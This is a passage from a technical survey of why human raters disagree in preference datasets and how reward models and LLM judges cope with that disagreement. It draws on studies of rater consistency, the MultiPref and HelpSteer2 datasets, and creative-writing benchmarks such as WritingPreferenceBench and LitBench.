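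$$2p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[2q(1-q)] + 2\,\text{Var}(q)$$

The last term is the disagreement that comes from stable differences between people. With a true share of 56%, two raters disagree 49% of the time. If raters reverse their own choices 10% of the time, stable differences account for the other 39 points. If they reverse them 49% of the time, stable differences account for none of the disagreement, and every rater is choosing at random with about the same probabilities. The formula assumes that a rater's two choices are independent. People who remember their earlier choice will seem more consistent than they are, so a tester should hide it and wait a few days before asking again.

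Few preference datasets have the same person judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Consistency was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Participants could also choose "about the same", so some of the other 24 judgements may have been ties rather than reversals. Ten people is a small sample, but one might expect their preferences to be unusually firm because they were judging answers to their own questions.

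Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 683 pairs of very similar items where the same person rated both, and in 20% of these pairs the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no opinion but answers because someone asked. Another rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers class this as a constructed preference, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind.

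Of 44 inconsistent cases with identical text, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. They also report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and did well on unambiguous items, which suggests carelessness is only part of the explanation.

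### Clarifying the request

Having raters label the same item twice can't show whether they disagree because of taste or because they interpret the request differently. A rater who always reads an ambiguous prompt the same way will look consistent, and so will one who always takes "helpful" to mean informative while a colleague takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Clarifying the request can separate these differences in interpretation from differences in taste.

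Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Contextualized Evaluations*, with prompts such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer may depend on whether the user has high blood pressure. They had language models write follow-up questions with answers, showed these to some of the raters, and collected 2,700 human ratings in all. The chatbots also saw this added context in one condition, while in another only the raters saw it and the chatbot answers stayed the same.

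Adding context raised agreement between human raters by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, an increase that was only sometimes statistically significant. Agreement between LLM judges rose by 3 to 10 points. The small effect on people suggests that missing context was not the main cause of their disagreement. But the raters were judging on behalf of an imaginary user with a long list of requirements, and the chatbots they compared were close in quality, so the experiment may understate how much a real user's clarification would raise agreement.

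### Answers that are hard to tell apart

People also disagree when they see little difference between the options. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared systems that write research reports and found that people agreed less when the systems were similar in quality than when one was strong, one middling and one weak. On Chatbot Arena, where voters can declare a tie, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were more common between closely matched models. For pairs of models whose non-tie votes split almost evenly, the median tie rate was 21%.

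A draw is weak evidence that two answers are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) analysed three Arena-style datasets in which 30 to 40% of contests ended in draws. Rating systems predicted outcomes 1 to 3% better when they ignored draws in updating the models' ratings, and the paper suggests that a draw may depend on the query as well as the models.

Similarity can even make votes more decisive. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found this for near-copies of the same model on Chatbot Arena, although a theory based on limited attention predicts the opposite. One possible reason is that closely related models share a style. Voters who like or dislike that style feel the same way about both answers, so their votes depend on the remaining differences. Two answers of equal quality but very different style can therefore divide voters more than two similar ones.

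How raters read may help identify indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded people's reading as they compared answers. Raters who reread text were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree. Going back and forth is more consistent with a hard choice than with carelessness, but it doesn't show why the choice was hard.

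### Stable differences in taste and values

Agreement tends to be lower on subjects where taste matters more. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts and 0.37 on daily life. Across all subjects, two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs.

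The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels and infers that most of its model's remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. This inference is too strong. If about 83% of experts favoured one report in every pair, two experts would agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always chose the favoured report would match about 83% of their labels.

Experts given a clear task can still disagree because their values differ. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined experts' ratings in mental health safety testing and attributed their disagreement to different frameworks and norms, not to demographics. To separate values from taste in style, a tester could ask raters which answer is better written and which one the assistant ought to give. If raters agree on the first question but consistently disagree on the second, their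 disagreement is about values.

According to the review in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), earlier research on language annotation generally attributes disagreement between raters less to random mistakes than to systematic causes, including ambiguity, context and taste. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preference datasets should preserve legitimate variation, but concedes that it is still hard in practice to distinguish from annotation error.

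### What divides raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to sort these causes in ordinary preference data in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). They released the individual labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had published only aggregated ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators from a pool of 189, who could call one answer slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators from a pool of around 1,000. These annotators rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from the differences. HelpSteer2's original release had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

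A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. These rates alone don't prove that tastes differ. If every pair had an obviously better answer and each of four annotators independently chose the wrong one 10% of the time, 34% of pairs would still contain a disagreement.

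To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Several causes could apply to one pair, so the shares in each column add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
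| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or otherwise faulty answers | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. Annotators tend to favour longer answers overall, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Aesthetic taste mattered most in creative requests, such as the Jabberwocky recipe. The share of disagreements with each cause also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why disputes over safety and refusals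 were so much more common in that dataset.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements, because factors such as length, complexity and how annotators read an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of them. This figure combines taste with ambiguity, although a clearer prompt could resolve some of the ambiguous cases. The researchers also reached it by reading the answers, without asking the annotators to judge them again. They couldn't detect careless clicks this way, and their "errors" category mostly covers faults in an answer that some annotators missed or minded less. Their own labels agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6). The study makes a good case that many disagreements have an understandable reason, but it can't show what proportion would persist if the same annotators judged the answers again.

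### Reward models stay decisive where raters split

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the two datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every individual label. The table shows the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model assigned to the answer it scored higher. A calibrated model should assign a probability closer to 0.5 when raters disagree.

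| How raters voted | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Preferences diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Some strongly preferred each answer | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

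On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about pairs that raters disagreed on than about pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it was less confident about the disputed pairs, but by only three percentage points.

Training on majority choices instead of individual labels makes a reward model more certain of a preference, and larger panels strengthen the effect. Suppose 60% of people prefer the pickpocket metaphor to the river and similar metaphors. With individual labels, the best-fitting score gap is 0.41. If the training data instead contain the majority choice of 25 people per pair, the pickpocket wins 85% of the time and the best-fitting gap rises to 1.70, even though 40% of people still don't share the preference.

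Training on all the labels lowered the models' confidence but hardly helped them identify divisive pairs. A direct test treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement and measured how often a contested pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one (AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5). On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels reached 0.458 and the one trained on all labels 0.438. Two leading reward models of 2024, from the Skywork and Nemotron families, reached 0.494 and 0.400. Models designed to predict the spread of opinion did better, at 0.55 to 0.65 across the two datasets. Keeping every label therefore doesn't solve the problem if the model still gives each answer a single score.

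With a widely used Arena prompt, an LLM judge picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed (73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). LLM judges can also penalise sensible requests for clarification. In a separate test on underspecified prompts, responses that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94 out of 10, while answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48.

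These models are now two years old, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### Two kinds of subjective pair

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined whether scores predict what share of people will prefer an answer. They distinguished two kinds of subjectivity. A prompt may allow several correct answers, as a request for a metaphor does, or the two answers may be paraphrases of each other.

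The test set had 150 pairs of answers, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators sorted the pairs into categories and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The researchers compared the average of the three estimates with the predictions of a DeBERTa-V3 reward model, a popular open model at the time. The human figures are therefore guesses about what other people would prefer, which the researchers say gave more reliable results than asking three people for their own preferences.

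The correlation was 0.802 (approximate 95% interval 0.66 to 0.89) on the 44 pairs with a single correct answer and 0.572 (0.43 to 0.69) on the 106 with several. People's estimates may have varied less on the subjective prompts, which would lower the correlation through range restriction. But the average error also rose, from 16 to 26 percentage points, so range restriction can't fully explain the difference.

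Smaller groups allow much weaker conclusions. On datasets that the reward model wasn't trained on, the correlation was only 0.251 for subjective prompts and 0.694 for the others, but the second figure is based on ten pairs, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.92. The category counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports 106 subjective pairs, but its counts by dataset are 66 and 34, which add up to 100.

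The second kind of subjectivity had no clear effect. The correlation was 0.631 on the 26 pairs of paraphrases and 0.640 on the rest, and the average error was smaller for paraphrases (18 points against 24). The results of Padmakumar and colleagues therefore support a drop only where a prompt has several correct answers, although their abstract claims a weak correlation in both cases. The correlation probably holds for paraphrases because a reward model gives similar scores to similar texts, which is right when people have no reason to prefer either. Different correct answers, such as the river and the pickpocket, share no wording that would keep their scores close.

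### When to correct labels towards agreement

Many developers treat agreement between raters as the sign of a good label, often with reason. If three raters each mislabel a pair independently 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. With five raters, that falls to about 6%. Disagreement can also be hard to learn from. Zeng, Dai and colleagues trained reward models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and found that diverse preferences harmed the smaller ones more (*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, 2024).

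Skywork-Reward-V2 shows that careful data curation can produce strong reward models. In the automatic stage, Liu and colleagues kept existing labels without further checks where their best reward model confidently agreed with them, and used a second model, trained only on human-verified data, to help select the rest. The resulting models led seven benchmarks, including one made up of individual Arena votes, so the gains weren't confined to tests with one correct answer. But average accuracy on individual votes can rise even if a model gets worse at predicting the votes of a minority.

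*Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels on which raters disagree. Its data are generated videos, each rated by four people on several qualities. A video enters the "elite" set if all four ratings match, or if just one differs by one point, so even a two-to-two split between neighbouring grades counts as low quality. A scorer trained on the elite set then rescores the remaining videos, which made up 28.8% of the data for action consistency and 42.9% for motion effects. Each corrected label is a single value and loses the spread of the original ratings, although the paper describes its reward model as distributional.

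With ties included, the corrected data improved accuracy from 58.6% to 60.6% on action and from 65.7% to 71.7% on motion. The test had 100 pairs, so the gains are about two and six pairs. Zhai and colleagues describe the test pairs as "high-fidelity". If that means pairs on which raters clearly agreed, the test can't show whether the method has removed a minority taste.

The method is reasonable for action consistency, because whether a video shows a teacher teaching is close to a question of fact, and a rater who disagrees with all the others has probably made a mistake. But the dataset also has ratings of aesthetic quality, where the filter would not distinguish a rater's stable dislike of some visual style from noise.

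Filtering raters by their own consistency avoids treating every dissenter as mistaken, but it isn't neutral. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. On a 100-point scale, the more consistent half of raters had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. They treat this as evidence that unstable judgements bias the result towards leniency, but it may partly be an effect of the scale, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. Either way, the filter removes many of the more lenient raters, and the researchers haven't tested whether it produces a better reward model.

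Disagreement between raters should be corrected as error if it disappears on a second reading or once the prompt is clear, but if the same people dissent in the same direction on pair after pair, correcting it removes their taste from the data. Suppose 20% of readers always prefer a rhymed poem to an unrhymed one of equal quality, and three random readers judge each pair. The rhymed poem gets 20% of the individual votes but wins only 10% of the majorities. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, it wins 1.5% of them. A reward model trained on those pairs would score poems as if almost nobody liked rhyme, and testing it on pairs filtered in the same way would not reveal the error.

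## How well reward models predict which creative writing people prefer

Reward models' accuracy differs widely between two benchmarks of creative writing. On WritingPreferenceBench, four scalar reward models chose the text that annotators preferred 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. On LitBench, a scalar reward model agreed with readers 78% of the time. Both figures can be right because the benchmarks differ in who wrote the texts, who judged them and what data the reward models were trained on.

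### Trained annotators and texts by language models

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected that reward models do well on standard tests mainly because they detect errors, so in *Beyond Correctness* they built WritingPreferenceBench from pairs of texts that are, as far as possible, free of errors. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, covering 51 kinds of writing from poems and fantasy stories to slogans and cover letters.

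Two creative-writing instructors outlined the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full requests, and the instructors checked them. One request was for a poem about a broken refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. After eight hours of training, eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, rated answers from 0 to 3. A 3 meant original writing fit for publication, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. The researchers kept a pair of answers if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths did not differ too much.

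They tested seven reward models and 14 LLM judges. The table shows all the reward models and four of the judges.

| Scorer | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-Qwen, 7B) | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
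| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-Qwen, 14B) | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5, 7B) | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The 52.7% is the plain average of the eight scalar results. Ying and colleagues call it statistically indistinguishable from chance, but RM-Mistral's 62.6% in English is well above chance. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would score within about three points of 50% in 95 of 100 tries. The average may also contain a mistake. The larger Skywork model and AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, have identical English scores in all eight genres, which suggests that someone copied a row by accident. Both Skywork models are also a generation older than the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The average shows that these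 four models performed poorly overall, but it is weaker evidence about scalar reward models as a class.

The 81.8% given for generative reward models in the paper's abstract is also misleading, because it is one model's English score. The six generative results average about 65%. Ying and colleagues' own table casts doubt on their inference that a model has to reason in writing before it can judge creative quality. The two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models both write out their reasoning, yet their English scores are 25 points apart. The 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%, and those built for extended reasoning did no better than the rest.

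o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs. That is about four standard errors below chance, too far to be bad luck, so o3 must have systematically preferred texts that the annotators rejected. All 14 judges scored above chance on Chinese fiction (50.6% to 80.2%) and below chance on Chinese promotional writing (28.0% to 47.5%), with over 100 pairs in each genre. The judges seem to share a standard for promotional writing that differs from the annotators'.

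The most extreme genre results are weaker evidence. Ying and colleagues stress that scalar models' accuracy ranged from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres, but both extremes come from Chinese poetry. Nearly all the published percentages for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so it probably has only 11 pairs, which would make the extremes 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11. If all 21 scorers guessed at random, one or two of them would be expected to get a score at least that low or at least that high.

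Some of the cues that the benchmark set out to remove appear to remain. Preferred English texts still average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. Under their guidelines, annotators also judge whether a text follows the request, holds together and uses correct grammar, so their ratings measure craft as well as taste. In English, the ratings average 2.9 for preferred texts and 1.6 for rejected ones, a large difference on a four-level scale. Most pairs therefore contain one text that the annotators considered publishable and one they considered predictable or formulaic, which makes the reward models' low scores more surprising.

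With three annotators and no ties, at least two always prefer the same text, so a 2 to 1 split can get the same label as a unanimous verdict. It is also unclear whether removing errors caused the low scores. Ying and colleagues contrast them with accuracies of up to 95% on RewardBench, but the two benchmarks differ in prompts, texts and raters. A cleaner test would be to add errors back into the rejected texts and check whether the same models' accuracy rose.

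### Reddit readers and stories by people

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs stories written for the same prompt on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer each other's prompts with short fiction and readers upvote what they like. The story with more upvotes counts as preferred. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards.

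Upvotes depend on more than quality. Earlier stories have more time to collect them, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the later story was more popular. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. The more popular story was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until it was longer only half the time. Even with much more training data, small reward models levelled off at 65% accuracy without the timing rule and at 70% without the length balancing.

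Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate off-the-shelf judge at 73%, and most other large proprietary judges scored around 70%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58% off the shelf, but a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 8B reached 78% after training on LitBench. A generative model that output only its verdict also reached 78%. Training it to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%, the opposite of what Ying and colleagues would predict.

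Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to find out what voters preferred. Winners often had an unexpected twist or a good punchline, while losers tended to be dry or confusing. The researchers also fitted a linear model to 32 automatically extracted features, and it correctly predicted 61.2% of the votes. Dialogue with wit or dark humour counted in a story's favour, and sustained first-person narration counted most strongly against it. These could be signs of good writing or just of this forum's taste.

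An upvote is also weaker evidence of preference than a direct comparison, because a reader may have upvoted both stories or opened only one. The filters allow a pair with 14 and 10 upvotes, a difference that could easily reverse with a different set of visitors. Nobody could predict such labels perfectly, so the best possible score on LitBench is below 100%, but it is unknown how close the 78% is to that limit.

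The researchers also tested their reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 British and American crowd workers compared the two, giving 10 to 13 judgements per pair. They chose the story the model ranked higher 56.4% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, reported 57% against 41%, gave a disagreement rate of 40%, and said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on these stories.

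A share of 56.4% is modest for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories, and corresponds to a score gap of only 0.26 under the Bradley-Terry model. With some 400 to 520 judgements, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 61% if every judgement were independent. Judgements of the same pair are not independent, so the real interval is wider. The preference may have been weak because the stories were alike, since only two related models wrote them.

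As with Arena votes, the overall share doesn't distinguish the scorer's errors from differences between people. The reward model may have picked the story most people preferred for every prompt, or it may have picked the wrong story for 44% of them. Results for each pair would help to tell these cases apart.

### How 52.7% and 78% can both hold

| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
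| Who wrote the texts | 20 language models | Reddit users |
| Kind of writing | 51 kinds, including poems, adverts and fiction | Short stories |
| Source of the labels | Trained annotators using a rubric | Differences in upvotes |
| Length | Winners longer on average | Winners equally often longer and shorter |
| Reward models | Ready-made | Trained on 43,827 similar pairs |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 49.3% English, 52.0% Chinese | 71.0% |
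| o4-mini as judge | 56.6% English, 43.5% Chinese | 70.0% |

Two LLM judges were tested on both LitBench and the English part of WritingPreferenceBench, without special training for either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 22 points lower on WritingPreferenceBench than on LitBench, and o4-mini scored 13 points lower. This large gap exists without any reward model training, so it must come from the texts, the labels or the instructions to the judges. The instructions probably explain some of it, because Fein and colleagues picked the most accurate of several prompts for each family of judges for LitBench, and some of those prompts told the judge to predict Reddit votes.

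Training on the same kind of data explains another part of the difference between the two benchmarks. This training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on LitBench from 58% to 78%, whereas Ying and colleagues tested only ready-made reward models. The gain depends heavily on how similar the test data is to the training data. When Fein and colleagues ran their best reward model on five other sets of writing preferences, which consist largely of edited language-model drafts, it scored 66.8% on one set of 301 pairs and between 47.2% and 53.8% on the other four. Over all 4,736 pairs it was right 52.0% of the time, almost exactly the average of the scalar models on WritingPreferenceBench.

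A reward model can therefore learn what one community votes for in one genre, but what it learns has transferred poorly to other writing and other raters. The 78% result doesn't show that the model can identify good fiction. Scalar models might still be able to learn the annotators' standards despite the 52.7% result, and training one on half of the commissioned ratings and testing it on the other half would check this directly.

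### Expert and lay readers can prefer opposite texts

The labels discussed so far come from Reddit users, crowd workers and trained annotators. A reward model can look good or bad depending on which group supplies the labels, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the standard American degree in creative writing, and three language models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

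The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) date from 2024. The researchers gave them instructions and examples in one condition, and fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works in the other. The table shows how often each group judged the AI passage better written.

| Readers | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 27% | 58% |
| General | 57% | 70% |

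The 27% and 57% are calculated from the published odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. Reading the ratios as ordinary odds therefore exaggerates the contrast. The ratio of 0.13 means that experts chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one, not eight times.

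In the first condition, a scorer that always chose the human passage would match 73% of the experts' votes but only 43% of the general readers'. One that always chose the AI passage would match 27% of the experts' votes and 57% of the general readers'. Each would score above chance with one group and below chance with the other without reading the passages.

The groups also differed in how much their members agreed with each other. Cohen-style kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41 among experts judging writing quality and 0.08 among general readers. With the shares in the table, this means that two experts agreed about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%. These rates limit how well any scorer can do. If two random readers agree with probability $a$, the share of individual votes that even a perfect scorer can expect to match is at most

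$$\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right)$$

The limit is about 87% for the experts and 66% for the general readers. If the crowd workers in the LitBench study disagreed as much as these general readers did, the reward model's 56.4% was much closer to the limit than it looks.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes. Carelessness could also have lowered it, but it can't be the only cause, because random clicking would not produce a consistent preference for AI passages. The experts may be biased too. They wrote the human passages, and although none of them judged their own work, they were comparing AI text with the work of writers with similar training. They marked down passages that an AI detector flagged, partly because of clichés. General readers were much less sensitive to such signs.

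After fine-tuning, experts and lay readers favoured the same side, but they still did not fully agree. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) analysed majority verdicts from an experiment of the same design and found that the gap between the two groups on writing quality fell from 38.7 to 6.7 points, which was no longer statistically significant. With 90 verdicts per group, however, the margin of error on the gap is about 14 points, and taking majorities discards information needed to detect a smaller difference. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who analysed individual votes, still found a significant difference of 12 points.

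*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) lists five earlier comparisons of human and AI writing. Ordinary readers preferred the AI writing in two of them, one of which compared it with canonical poets such as Shakespeare, while literary experts preferred professional writers in two others. In the fifth, students judged AI writing about equal to other students' work. The studies used different texts and models, so these results alone can't prove that expertise made the difference. Marco and colleagues therefore modelled readers' preferences from features of the texts and found two main types of reader. One type, made up largely of lay readers, gave weight to readability, sentence complexity and varied vocabulary.

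Experts are not necessarily the correct judges. A publisher of literary fiction has good reason to want a reward model that predicts what MFA readers prefer, while a company whose customers want bedtime stories has good reason to use those customers' preferences instead. But developers who mix the two kinds of label train the model on contradictory data, and a Bradley-Terry score for the mixture may not reflect either group's preferences.

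### Professionals agree on standards and divide over taste

Choosing professionals as the reference group doesn't settle every comparison either, because they also disagree among themselves. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 creative professionals from 13 countries to judge advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and app designs made by AI models, and studied where they disagreed. The benchmark contains no prose and tests no reward models, but the question of which parts of a creative judgement trained people share applies to writing as well.

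The professionals compared outputs in pairs, explained their choices and rated each output from 1 to 5 on whether it followed the prompt, whether a professional could use it, and how appealing it looked. Hopkins and colleagues report more agreement about following the prompt than about visual appeal. Evaluators readily agreed on faults such as illegible text or a confusing layout. Once an output was technically sound, they increasingly cited personal preference. For example, one professional found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another professional thought it looked cheap.

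Agreement among evaluators, measured with Kendall's W (1 if all evaluators rank the outputs identically), also depended on the stage of the work. For advertising images, W rose from 0.345 for first ideas to 0.549 for final refinements, as comments turned to checkable matters such as typography. For web pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.333. These values indicate weaker agreement than they may seem to, because with five evaluators per field, random rankings would give an average W of 0.20. A W of 0.549 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.44 between two evaluators' rankings, and a W of 0.333 to a correlation of 0.17.

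Hopkins and colleagues interpret the fall for web pages as a shift from shared standards to taste. Their evaluators' comments support this, but the evaluators may simply have seen little difference in quality between the pages. By the last stage, all four models' pages had average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4.

If writing works the same way, professionals would mostly agree on whether a slogan fits the brief but disagree on whether its tone is bold or crass. WritingPreferenceBench probably captures more of the judgements people share, because its annotators practised on 50 examples with agreed ratings and then used a common rubric.

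### Reward models trained to judge stories

Two projects from 2026 train reward models for fiction. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) started with over 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. The labels gave no reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis and a verdict for each pair. They kept the roughly 1,400 cases in which its verdict matched the screenwriter's regardless of which story was shown first, and fine-tuned a generative reward model on them. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched the label, on the remaining screenwriters' pairs and extra pairs on which several language models agreed unanimously.

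On 500 new pairs, the largest version agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. The 95% interval for the largest version runs from about 64% to 72%, so its lead over Claude is less certain than its lead over the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers had chosen pairs that differed in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and plot coherence, which may have made them easier to judge than two good stories picked at random.

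Li and colleagues credit the written reasoning for the advantage over the Bradley-Terry model. On LitBench, however, a Bradley-Terry model a quarter of the size reached 78%, and written reasoning lowered accuracy. The results could be compatible if reasoning helps most when human labels are scarce. With only a few thousand screenwriters' judgements, a model may benefit from what Gemini has already learned about stories, while with LitBench's 43,827 pairs it can learn readers' preferences directly. Neither team has tested this explanation.

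A reward model that agrees with people on only 68% of pairs can evidently still improve stories, at least by the evaluators' standards. The researchers used one to train a 72-billion-parameter model to write stories, then had people compare the results on 300 new prompts. Evaluators preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%, with ties in the rest. The model also won 62.7% of comparisons with a version trained the same way but on the Bradley-Terry scores.

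The more recent *StoryAlign*, by Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), includes a benchmark of 1,133 prompts. For each prompt, the scorer must pick the best of four stories, so guessing gives 25%. Seven general-purpose reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and GPT-4o as a judge scored 66.3%. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 100,000 pairs to make their own reward model, StoryReward, which raised its score from 53.5% to 75.0%. Existing reward models tended to favour stories by language models over stories by people.

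These figures depend heavily on language models' judgements. To label the benchmark, Xia and colleagues had four language models score the stories, and people ranked them from scratch only when the scores differed widely. Otherwise, people checked the models' majority verdict, which they may have been inclined to accept. LLM judges therefore have an advantage on this test. So does StoryReward, because a language model also chose the winner in roughly half of its training pairs. About 6,000 pairs rank two human stories by their popularity on a Chinese website. Most of the rest were labelled on the assumption that a human original is better than a machine's rewrite of it, or that a model writes a better continuation when it has seen the human one. The researchers checked each assumption on 20 examples.

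WQRM, a reward model that another group trained to judge writing quality, scored 24.0% on the benchmark, about the same as guessing. The LitBench model also scored near chance on that group's tests of writing quality. Xia and colleagues did not test StoryReward on LitBench or on the screenwriters' pairs, so their results don't show how much of the 75.0% depends on how they made their labels.

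## Whose values and styles the scores follow

In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, MFA-trained readers and general readers preferred opposite passages, so no single score could agree with both. Religious and secular users may want different advice, and one audience may like warm, chatty answers that another finds tiresome. These differences are easier to predict than individual taste, because knowing a reader's group helps predict their choice.

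Suppose a share $p_G$ of group G and a share $p_H$ of group H prefer answer A to answer B, with $p_G$ above one half and $p_H$ below it. Without further information, a reward model predicts the same share for everyone, $\sigma(r(x,A)-r(x,B))$. If this is above one half, the score sides with G. The model is steerable if adding a description $c$ of the reader to the prompt moves the prediction to the share in that reader's group:

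$$\sigma\big(r(x,c_G,A)-r(x,c_G,B)\big)\approx p_G \qquad \sigma\big(r(x,c_H,A)-r(x,c_H,B)\big)\approx p_H$$

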